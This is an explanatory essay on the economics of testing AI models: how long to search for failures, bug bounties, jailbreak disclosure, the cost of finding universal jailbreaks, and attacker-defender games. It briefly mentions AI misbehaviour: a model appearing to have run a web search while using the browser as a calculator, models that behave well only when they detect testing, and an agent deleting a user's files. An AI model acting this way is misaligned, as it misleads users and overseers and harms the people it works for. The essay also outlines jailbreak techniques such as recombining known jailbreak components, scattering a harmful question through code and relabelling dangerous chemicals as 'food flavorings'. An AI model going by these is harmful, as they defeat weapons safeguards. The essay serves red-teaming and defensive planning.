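
Training a model on an attacker's attacks can make such a measurement misleading. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against earlier models but failed almost completely against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. That training might teach even a weak model to resist GPT-Red in particular. GPT-Red's record against older models would then overstate q₁ for the new one, and its failure would be weaker evidence than that record suggests. An attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training would give better evidence.

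Trials are also easy to overcount. An expert who sends 100 prompts, basing each on the last reply, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. A second trial requires a different expert who starts without the first one's notes.

Testers with a small budget can also search for rare failures in stages. They score each answer for severity, keep the tenth of the prompts with the worst answers, try variations on those, and keep the worst tenth again. Five rounds reach answers that only one prompt in 100,000 would produce. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a method of this kind to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. The method only works for failures that vary by degree, such as excessive length, because testers need to rank answers in the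 early rounds. Their prompts were artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their figures as failure rates in real use.

### When the trials are not what they seem

All these formulas assume that trials are independent, but many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse its neighbours too. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides n by

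1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a ceiling of about 2 per cent instead of 0.6.

A model that refuses a prompt once may still have a substantial chance of giving a harmful answer if asked again, as Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. Testing each prompt several times helps only if the developer reports how often the answers were harmful. Anthropic sampled five answers from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. As Kaur notes, it didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per answer, which is what users experience.

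The test inputs also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Without some link between test prompts and real ones, a clean result puts no limit on failures after release.

OpenAI tried to forecast how often a model would fail after release by taking the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and having the unreleased model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues found that the forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was furthest off for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

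After releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI audited 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of any one new kind at about 4 in a million conversations. But Williams and colleagues claimed only to have ruled out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000, mainly because they assumed that the audit might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have a 93 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of that size.

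In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) calculate that if there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is the kind that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time, 1,000 tests with no misbehaviour reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. They also calculate that the same tests are worthless as evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then.

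Clean results also go out of date. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule out a new failure caused by a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent and found that its reliability changed even between logged updates. They estimated that after about five weeks this drift made an old score as uncertain as the largest update did, though the estimate is imprecise.

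### When a result cannot change the decision

A test can give strong evidence and still not be worth paying for. Its value of information is how much it reduces the expected loss from the decision that follows, so a test has no value for a decision it can't change, even if the test is cheap.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious flaw. Releasing it with the flaw would cost $50 million, and extra safeguards would remove the danger for $20 million. With no test, the developer releases the model and expects to lose $10 million. It could instead hire the team that breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team breaks the model, the chance of a flaw rises to 69 per cent and the safeguards are worth buying. If the team fails, the chance drops below 3 per cent and the developer releases the model. The expected cost before paying the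 team falls to $6.2 million, so the test is worth up to $3.8 million.

The team that breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones would be worth nothing here, because the developer would release the model whatever the team found. The chance of a flaw would rise to 21 per cent if the team broke the model and fall to 14 per cent if it didn't.

With the better team, the value of one campaign depends on how much harm the flaw would do:

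| Cost of releasing the flaw | Decision with no test | After a clean campaign | After a successful attack | Most the campaign is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Release | Release | Release | Nothing |
| $50 million | Release | Release | Add safeguards | $3.8 million |
| $500 million | Add safeguards | Release | Add safeguards | $4.8 million |
| $5 billion | Add safeguards | Add safeguards | Add safeguards | Nothing |

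The clean result itself changes what the developer does only in the $500 million case. In the $5 billion case, one clean campaign isn't enough evidence for the developer to go without the safeguards, but two independent ones would be, so the developer should either plan for two or skip the testing and buy the safeguards.

In the $50 million case, repeating the campaign after a clean result could not change the release decision. A successful attack the second time would only bring the chance of a flaw back to 20 per cent, a level at which the developer was already willing to release. The repeat could still be worth its cost if it found something to repair, which is the benefit the stopping formula counts.

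That benefit depends on having people to do the repairs. Zhang and Esposito show that an evaluation is worthless if the repair schedule is fixed in advance, or if the company could repair everything at no cost, since it would do so anyway. Between these extremes, evaluation helps by showing which repairs to make and in what order. They suggest checking whether findings wait for an engineer. If they do, the next dollar should probably go to repair. If engineers deal with each finding as it arrives, it should probably go to more testing.

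## When it pays to find and repair failures after release

A developer can also release a model with some failures still in it and spend money on finding and repairing them while people use it. The stopping formula accounts for this through D, the extra cost of an escaped failure, which depends on how long the failure stays in the product. Suppose the $500,000 used for D in the worked example consists of $25,000 of harm a day for 20 days, 15 before somebody reports the failure and five more before the developer repairs it. If the developer could halve the 20 days, D would fall to $250,000, and the best length of search before release would drop from about 50 days to 37. The total expected cost would fall by $2.8 million, so the developer should pay at most that much to halve the time.

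### Why cheap patches favour early release

Software companies have long released products with bugs and patched them later. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) traces this to the cost of a patch, which is nearly the same whether a thousand people install it or a hundred million. A carmaker that finds a fault after selling a million cars has to spend $500 million if each repair costs $500. A software company might spend $1 million writing a patch and almost nothing copying it. If finding the fault before the sale would have cost either company $2 million, the carmaker should have looked for it, but the software company was right not to.

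A patch also costs less per customer as the market grows, so a seller that expects many customers has a reason to release early with more bugs and invest heavily in patching.

Releasing early and repairing failures later can be good for users. In the model, a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A likely reason is that the seller loses only its profit by delaying, while users lose whatever the product is worth to them beyond its price. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) also let two sellers compete. The seller whose product was worth more to customers always released earlier than a monopolist would. Its product had more bugs at first, but customers got better support afterwards.

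The argument also applies to accidents caused by an AI model if the people harmed also benefit from having the model early. It is much weaker for misuse, because an extortion gang's victims gain nothing from the gang's early access to a model.

### What users find

Users also help find failures after release. August and Niculescu (2013) report in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was getting 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010. They also quote a 2002 memo in which Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, credited error reports with helping to eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP. Many of these errors depend on the other programs and files on a user's machine, so testers often can't reproduce them.

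In August and Niculescu's model, users find bugs at a rate that grows with the number of users and the share who send reports. Suppose that a user has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a certain failure on any day, and that one in ten of those who meet it reports it:

| Number of users | Average wait for the first report | People affected by then | People affected during a five-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|
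| 500,000 | 20 days | 10 | 2 or 3 |
| 50 million | 5 hours | 10 | 250 |

With 500,000 users, the public finds the failure about as fast as the testers in the worked example would. Fifty million users find it a hundred times sooner, but on average ten people still suffer from it first. Far more people then run into it while the developer repairs it. The developer of a popular chatbot therefore gains more from repairing failures quickly than from getting more reports.

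August and Niculescu found that a company should sometimes respond to a rise in user reporting by releasing later, so that its own testers find more of the bugs first. This happens when reports are expensive to process compared with the harm the bugs do, and users find bugs more slowly than the testers. A user's report usually costs more to process than a tester's, because it may be vague or repeat a known bug. In one study they cite, recognising a duplicate could take more than 20 minutes. Delay can also be better when the company repairs bugs slowly, because users keep suffering from failures the company already knows about.

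An AI developer can keep testing after release, although August and Niculescu assume that the company stops on release day. OpenAI planned to keep its automated attackers running after it released GPT-5.6, and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreak that outsiders reported. Testing after release matters most for misuse, because people who misuse a model don't report the failure that helped them.

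### Paying outsiders to attack

A developer can also pay outsiders to look for ways to misuse its model, through payments called bug bounties. Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, pioneered them in 1995. Google, Microsoft and many others now offer them, although their benefits remain hard to quantify, according to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021).

A crowd can find what a fixed team misses because people think of different attacks. If one skilled person in 200 would think of a certain attack, a team of ten has a 5 per cent chance of including such a person, while a crowd of 339 has an 82 per cent chance. Giving the same ten people more time may not help.

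Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such crowds. Anthropic was testing filters meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological and similar weapons. In a two-month bounty programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then put a newer version online for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 for each hour the crowd worked.

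The different results may be partly luck. If one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, there is a 58 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 183 can. The systems also differed. The prototype refused many harmless questions, which may have made it harder to break, and the public demonstration graded answers automatically, which gave attackers quicker feedback than they would get in real life.

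A bounty costs little when nobody succeeds, because the developer pays for findings instead of hours. But the developer doesn't control how much searching it gets. If the prize is too small to attract good attackers, a lack of findings is little evidence that the model is safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could make the model answer five questions about biological dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made this a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000, but didn't state how many jailbreaks participants had found.

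Developers can use bounties before release too. Anthropic has offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet deployed, and its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a similar search. A developer can therefore have a crowd try varied attacks without first exposing the public to the failures.

### Researchers with nowhere to report

Outsiders who find a failure can't get it repaired sooner unless they can report it to someone who will repair it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that outsiders often have no safe way to report what they find. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received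 only an automated reply.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report one that concerns biological or chemical weapons, a researcher has to apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but it is unclear under these agreements whether the finder may warn the other companies. Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, and have an interest in grading them low.

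Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help people misuse the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but want the agreements to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix and warn governments and other affected developers. They also propose an independent clearing house, modelled on one that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would check each report, notify every affected company at once and give them a limited time to fix the problem before the finder could publish.

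Google objects that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for problems with a model's content, because fixing them takes long-term work by several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Their evidence comes largely from their own dealings with developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them. Still, Anthropic's new programme for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model suggests that more open reporting is practical. Anybody can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies, although Anthropic doesn't pay for reports.

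In the worked example, somebody reported each failure after 15 days. If researchers instead take 60 days to reach the right team, D rises from $500,000 to about $1.6 million, and the developer should search for 24 more days before release, at a cost of $4.8 million. A monitored inbox for failure reports could therefore be one of the cheapest safety measures a developer can buy.

### When repair comes too late

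A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repair it for everyone at once, or switch it off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government caused access to Claude Fable 5 to be shut down within days of its launch, after an alleged jailbreak for hacking.

Patching is less reliable for software that people run themselves, because some won't install the patch. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware spread through that flaw to more than 200,000 computers whose owners hadn't installed it. When a model's weights are published, someone who wants to misuse the model can deliberately keep the old version.

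Suppose the developer in the worked example is choosing between hosting its model and publishing the weights. In either case, an escaped failure lets misusers do $25,000 of harm a day. The harm lasts 20 days on the hosted model, as before, but continues for a year on downloaded copies, until people move to better models.

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of an escaped failure | $500,000 | $9.1 million |
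| Best length of search before release | 50 days | 109 days |
| Cost of that search | $10 million | $22 million |
| Failures left | 8 | 0.4 |

If the developer published the weights after 50 days of search, the eight remaining failures would do more than $70 million of harm, compared with $4 million on the hosted model. The table uses the exponential discovery curve, but the logarithmic curve fits the evidence better. On the logarithmic curve, the search budget for publishing the weights would be at least 18 times the budget for hosting, and the developer might do better not to publish them. The gap would be smaller for accidents, because honest users have a reason to install the repaired version.

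*Patching the Cloud* reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary software. A company that hosts its software does best to release it earlier and with more defects than a company that ships copies, even though the host bears more of the cost of those defects. The host also does best to patch a smaller share of them, so a company that can easily repair a failure won't necessarily do so.

Fast repair helps much less when a single misuse does all the damage. Suppose that outsiders who would report a failure take 15 days on average to find it, attackers take 60, and the repair takes another five days. Attackers then have a 26 per cent chance of using the failure before it is repaired. Halving the repair time lowers that chance only to 23 per cent. If the attack would do $100 million of harm, D is still $23 million, and the developer should put the money into finding the failure before release.

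A repair may also fail. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two kinds of attack that still worked against its first filters. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful question through computer code, or have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that its answer looked harmless. Anthropic built new filters that read the question and the answer together. In 1,700 hours of attacks on the new filters, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

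Waiting made the repair cheaper. The first filters added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running a model, and the new ones add about 1 per cent. A developer can sometimes gain by delaying a repair until it has a better method, as long as the failure does little harm in the meantime.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets a developer learn from real use while few people are exposed. If 500,000 people have the model instead of 50 million, two or three people will run into the failure during a five-day repair instead of 250. The developer can also choose first users who are likely to report problems. If nine in ten people who run into a failure report it, instead of one in ten, only about one person suffers from it before the first report.

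But a small group will probably miss rare failures. If a failure affects one user in 100,000 each day, a group of 1,000 has only a 12 per cent chance of encountering it in 13 days. If the developer then releases the model to 10 million people, about 100 of them will encounter it on the first day. An intermediate stage with 100,000 users would produce about one case a day, so several stages of increasing size are safer than one small preview.

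OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows the limits of a single small release stage. The 13-day preview gave OpenAI more time to strengthen its safeguards, but evidently didn't lead it to prevent the deletion of Matt Shumer's files a day after the public release. Since OpenAI knew of only a handful of similar cases even then, a small preview group could easily have encountered none. Trusted partners are also unlikely to behave like criminals, so a developer learns little about misuse from a preview unless it pays some of them to attack the model.

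A developer should decide how long to run a trial based on what the trial reveals. August and Niculescu calculate that if a company has few bugs and can handle reports cheaply, it should run a longer trial when it has more trial users, because it learns more each day. If reports are expensive to handle, it should end the trial sooner.

Staging is especially useful to a developer that plans to publish a model's weights, because the developer can host the model first. In the worked example, the developer could search privately for 50 days, host the model for 60 and then publish. Outsiders would find nearly all of the eight remaining failures while the developer could still repair them, and those failures would do about $4 million of harm. Continuing the private search from day 50 to day 109 would cost nearly $12 million and leave more failures in the published weights. Hosting first is the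 better plan in this example, provided that no single failure could cause a disaster during the 60 days.

### Which failures to look for first

A developer can leave mild accidental failures that users will notice and report until after release, as long as it has staff to repair them quickly. It should devote more of its search before release to failures that could do great harm in a single use, and to every kind of serious misuse if it is about to publish the weights.

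Developers should also search before release for failures that users don't notice. For example, a coding agent may write a program that works but lets intruders in. The user doesn't report a problem, so the agent can repeat the mistake in thousands of programs before anybody finds it. Repairing the agent then stops it from making the mistake again, but somebody still has to find and fix the flawed programs it has already written.

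## What an attack costs, and how that changes the right budget

The stopping formula treats the harm from an escaped failure as a fixed sum. That is reasonable for accidents, because users run into failures during ordinary work. An attacker has to look for a failure first, and spends money, computing or expert time on the search. Deterrence means that an attacker doesn't search because they expect it to leave them worse off. A developer can therefore prevent some misuse without finding every failure, if finding the remaining ones would take more resources than it is worth to an attacker.

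### The price of breaking four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the testing organisation that Gleave runs, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them automatically. They tried 1,000 random combinations, and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and hacking.

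To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They then tried the combinations that passed this and a second screening on all 72 requests for the area, and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
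|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely to work as random ones against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini, so a skilled attacker with the same tools would probably pay much less than the table suggests.

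For the two weaker models, the average cost is what FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and must confirm that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who screens combinations one at a time, tests each promising one on about 100 requests, and stops at the first success. They multiplied the price of a request by the number of requests needed per combination and the expected number of combinations tried. They raised the result if the successful combinations were near-copies of each other, since an attacker who misses one will tend to miss the rest. The estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area.

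The estimated cost of an attack depends a lot on how it is measured. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI put the price of breaking Grok's safeguards on hacking at $24, which is the average cost. The other method gives $206. FAR.AI also said that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every area. That claim is too strong, because Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

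The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three. If n combinations have all failed, an attacker choosing at random should expect to try at least n/3 before one works. The figure is the cost of trying that many, so it depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tested. Ten times as many failed combinations would have raised it to about $140,000. The figure is the same for Claude and GPT, so it can't be used to tell which is harder to break. It is also an average, so even if the expected cost were exactly $14,000, an attacker with $1,000 to spend would have about a 7 per cent chance of success.

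All these estimates count only what the developer charges for using the model. They leave out wages, the cost of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's, and the risk of getting caught. They also leave out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be much stronger. Before GPT-5.6 launched, the UK AI Security Institute's experts sometimes needed only hours to break its safeguards against hacking. OpenAI was still strengthening the safeguards then, but the result is a reason to doubt that $14,000 is the least a good attacker would have to spend.

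Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Their automated judge missed 24 per cent of the real jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample. Grok's typical price ranged from $120 to $925, depending on how the imagined attacker screens combinations. The models' ranking stayed the same under every such change, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

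### Ten minutes and seven hours

Attacker effort can also be measured in expert time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, that its experts attacked to get help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier model. Attacking the later model required a new universal jailbreak and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

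If each figure comes from a single search, luck could account for much of the ratio. If an expert has a constant chance of success in each minute, a 40-fold difference between two single searches gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true ratio of about 1 to about 1,600. The better evidence for a real improvement is that the old weakness was already public, while the new attack had to be invented.

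At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of work costs $1,400, up from about $33. That increase wouldn't discourage a gang that expects a ransom of $1 million, but it might discourage someone who lacks the skill and can't hire anyone who has it.

The improvement was uneven. The AI Security Institute found that other recent models could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that models were usually easier to jailbreak outside biology. It found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into building and testing safeguards. Grok's history fits this. According to Timm and colleagues, the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other area they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or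 more.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, gives more recent figures for how often attacks succeed. In its November 2026 tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 per cent chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 per cent chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 on average to break Astra and 18 to break Neon. Turning these numbers into prices would also require knowing what each attempt costs.

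### Why a success rate hides the price

Testers often report the share of harmful requests on which an attack works within a fixed number of queries, such as ten. A success on the first query then counts the same as a success on the tenth. The amount of computing needed to prepare each query can also differ greatly between attacks.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the computing that an attacker uses, including the computing used by any other models that help write the attack. They ran three attacks on small open models and recorded how much computing per request each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests. On one model with no safety training, the attacks that used the least and the most computing both succeeded on every request within ten queries, but the latter needed 6.4 times as much computing to succeed on half of them.

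An attacker can choose whichever working attack needs the least computing, so a developer that measures only a more demanding one will overrate its safeguards. In one family of models, the most demanding attack needed 20 times as much computing against the largest model as against the smallest, but the least demanding needed only 2.8 times as much. Safety training on another model raised the computing needed for the least demanding attack by 16 per cent, but made the model easier to break with the most demanding one.

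Later training can also reduce the computing an attack needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three successive stages of one model's training and found that the least demanding attack needed half as much computing after the last stage as after the first. A developer that tested the earlier version and released the later one would have overestimated the released model's resistance to attack.

None of these prices would deter an attacker, since even the slowest attack took at most about three minutes per request on a single graphics chip. Computing is also a poor measure of what it takes to attack a leading commercial model, where expert time and the loss of banned accounts may matter more. Whether the measure is hours or dollars, the useful figure is still the least that any known attack needs to succeed. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports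 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks partly by how easy they are to deploy.

### When attack stops paying

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models how much a developer should spend to raise the attacker's cost. It describes a game with one hidden flaw, in which the defender moves first. The defender buys a discovery rate m, which is how fast it finds and removes the flaw before anybody exploits it, and a repair rate μ, which is how fast it closes the flaw once an attacker is using it. The attacker sees both rates and then chooses its level of effort, x.

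Let v be the attacker's gain per unit of time while the flaw stays usable, r its search productivity and c its cost per unit of effort. (In the stopping formula, c was the developer's daily cost.) The attacker finds the flaw first with probability rx/(rx + m), and can then use it for an average time of 1/μ. Its expected profit is

(v/μ) · rx/(rx + m) − cx

The first small unit of effort buys a chance of r/m at a prize worth v/μ, so it brings in vr/(mμ). Each further unit brings in less. If the first unit doesn't cover its cost, no amount of effort will, so attack stops paying when

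mμ ≥ vr/c

The defender can reach this threshold with faster search, faster repair or both. Better safeguards help by lowering r or raising c. If an attack takes 40 times as much expert time to find, r and the product of m and μ that the defender needs both fall to a fortieth of their previous values.

In Majumdar and Chavan's example, v is 4, L (the defender's loss per unit of time during an attack) is 8, and every other parameter is 1, all in arbitrary units. With no extra spending, mμ is 1, below the threshold of 4, so attacking is worthwhile. At its best level of effort, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the defender's expected loss is 4.

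Suppose first that the defender can't change its repair speed. To deter the attacker it has to raise m from 1 to 4, and whether it should depends on the price of a unit of discovery:

| Price of a unit of discovery | Best discovery rate | Extra spending | Chance of a successful attack | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 33% | 2.67 | 3.83 |
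| 0.8 | 4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

At a price of 2 or more, the defender should buy nothing extra. Between 1 and 2 it should buy partial protection, which saves little, and at 1 or below it should buy full deterrence. In general, deterrence is worth buying if a unit of discovery costs at most

Lc/(2vr)

Deterrence is worthwhile if a unit of discovery costs the defender no more than the attacker's own cost, c/r, multiplied by half the ratio of the defender's loss to the attacker's gain. When a crime costs the defender ten times what it earns the attacker, the defender's search can be up to five times as expensive as the attacker's. If the loss only equals the gain, the defender has to search at no more than half the attacker's cost.

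A defender that ignores the attacker's response will spend too little. At a price of 1, a defender that assumes the attacker's effort will stay the same raises m only to 1.83, for a total cost of 3.42. Raising m to 4 would lower the total cost to 3, because the attacker would then give up.

The number of attempted attacks is a poor measure of whether the spending works. If v were 16 instead of 4, raising m from 1 to 4 would cut the chance of a successful attack from 75 to 50 per cent, even though the attacker would increase its effort by a third in response.

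### Why cheap attacks call for faster repair

A defender that can also buy faster repair should sometimes buy no extra search at all. Majumdar and Chavan set the price of a unit of discovery at 0.6 and a unit of repair speed at 1.2, and varied the attacker's cost. The best policies are as follows:

| Attacker's cost of effort | Extra spent on search | Extra spent on repair | Chance of a successful attack | Defender's total cost |
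|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 | 1.68 | 73% | 4.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.56 | 58% | 3.71 |
| 0.6 | 1.59 | 0.99 | 0 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extra search isn't worthwhile against expensive attacks, because the attacker stays away anyway, or against very cheap ones, because the attacker searches so hard that the defender usually loses the race. When an attack costs 0.125, for example, doubling search (m) would lower the chance of a successful attack only from 82 to 75 per cent. Doubling the speed of repair (μ) would lower it equally, because only the product of m and μ matters, but would also halve the time for which the attacker can use the flaw. Faster search would reduce the expected loss from 6.6 to 6.0, while faster repair would reduce it to 3.0, making repair a far better buy even though it costs twice as much per unit here.

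Search is worth even less once repair is fast, because each successful attack does less harm. If the defender could spend only on search, its best policy would lower its total cost by just 0.02.

The result depends on harm building up over time, as it does when a gang uses a jailbreak to break into one business after another. It doesn't hold if an attacker needs a dangerous answer only once, because the gain and the harm then come all at once. In that case μ drops out of the calculation, and the developer can only search faster or make the attack more expensive. Published weights are another exception, because the developer can't repair other people's copies. If a flaw stays usable for a year instead of 20 days, deterring attackers requires a discovery rate 18 times as high.

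### Attackers who can give up

Majumdar and Chavan assume that the attacker commits all its effort at the start and can't recover any of it, even if the defender finds the flaw the next day. A real attacker can search for a day, then decide from the results whether to continue. Its first hour of search is therefore worthwhile if there is probably something to find, no matter how fast the defender will search after that. Search before release still deters the attacker, because it lowers the chance that any flaws are left.

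An attacker who searches for profit follows the same stopping rule as the developer. In the worked example with 100 failures, eight are left on day 50, when a day of search costs $200,000 and finds an average of 0.4 failures worth $500,000 each. An attacker who could search equally well for the same price and gain $500,000 from each failure would make no profit either, and so would have no reason to search. But half of the developer's daily cost might come from delaying the release, which costs the attacker nothing. At $100,000 a day, the attacker would search until only four failures were left.

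A longer search before release can be worth the money if it makes the attacker give up. Another 14 days would cost the developer $2.8 million and remove four of the eight remaining failures. Preventing the harm from those four would save only $2 million. But if the attacker then gives up, the other four do no harm either, and the saving is $4 million. The best length of search then rises from 50 days to 64.

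The developer should pay for at most 20 extra days, though, because the eight failures would do only $4 million of harm in total. An attacker that could search for a tenth of the developer's price would continue until less than one failure was left. The developer would need 46 extra days, costing $9.2 million, to reach that point first, so it should stop on day 50 and accept that attackers will search. As in Majumdar and Chavan's game, extra search is worth most when attacks are neither very cheap nor very expensive.

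These figures are based on the exponential discovery curve and the assumption that every failure matters only for misuse. On the logarithmic curve, which fits software better, halving the discovery rate requires doubling the whole search, so discouraging attackers this way would cost much more.

### What the game leaves out

A real model has many flaws, and an attacker needs to find only one. If there are ten equally hidden flaws, the attacker's first unit of effort is ten times as likely to find one, so the threshold for mμ is ten times as high. Some flaws are also harder to find than others. If an attacker has more machines than the developer, it can find some that the developer's whole search missed, as in Böhme and Falk's illustration.

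The attacker in the game also knows m, μ and its own payoff. In practice, developers rarely publish how much they search, and an attacker who underestimates the search will attack anyway, perhaps losing money but still harming its victims. A secret search can still remove failures, but it can't deter attackers who don't know about it. Publishing the results of outside tests would help a developer with strong safeguards, but it would also show attackers which models are weak.

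Majumdar and Chavan call their numbers "illustrative rather than calibrated". FAR.AI's estimates give a rough idea of c/r for attackers with its tools, but a developer would also need to know what attackers gain, which varies enormously. A spammer may earn a few hundred dollars from a jailbreak, while an extortion gang may earn millions. No single level of search is right for deterring both, so the developer should ask which groups an extra month of search would deter.

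Money is also the wrong measure for some attackers. A terrorist group, or a state that wants to disable another country's power grid, may value success so highly that no realistic m and μ would deter it. But a small group can run out of money. A $14,000 search may be out of reach for someone with $5,000, however much they want the result, and so may a jailbreak that needs a rare expert for a group that can't recruit one. For attackers like these, a developer should judge its own search by the attacks it makes unaffordable or impossible, and by the failures it removes.

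### Turning to a weaker model

FAR.AI points out in its announcement that an attacker who can't break one model can try another. By its figures, an attacker facing a search that would cost more than $14,000 on Claude could instead find a universal jailbreak for Grok for a few hundred dollars at most.

This makes protection worth more to the individual developer than to everyone else. In the first example from the game, the attacker expects a profit of 1 when the defender spends nothing extra. If the attacker expects a profit of 0.5 from attacking a rival's model, the developer has to raise m only to 1.67 to make the rival the better target, instead of to 4 to make attacking its own model unprofitable. It would pay up to about 6 per unit of discovery to divert the attacker to the rival, compared with 1 to make the attack unprofitable. Both prevent the developer's own loss, but a diverted attacker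 harms somebody else.

Sending an attacker to a less capable model still prevents some harm, but that advantage may not last long. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Users can cheaply remove the refusals from open-weight models and switch off any filters. Strong safeguards on the best closed models therefore delay attackers, which gives defenders time to patch software and governments time to prepare.

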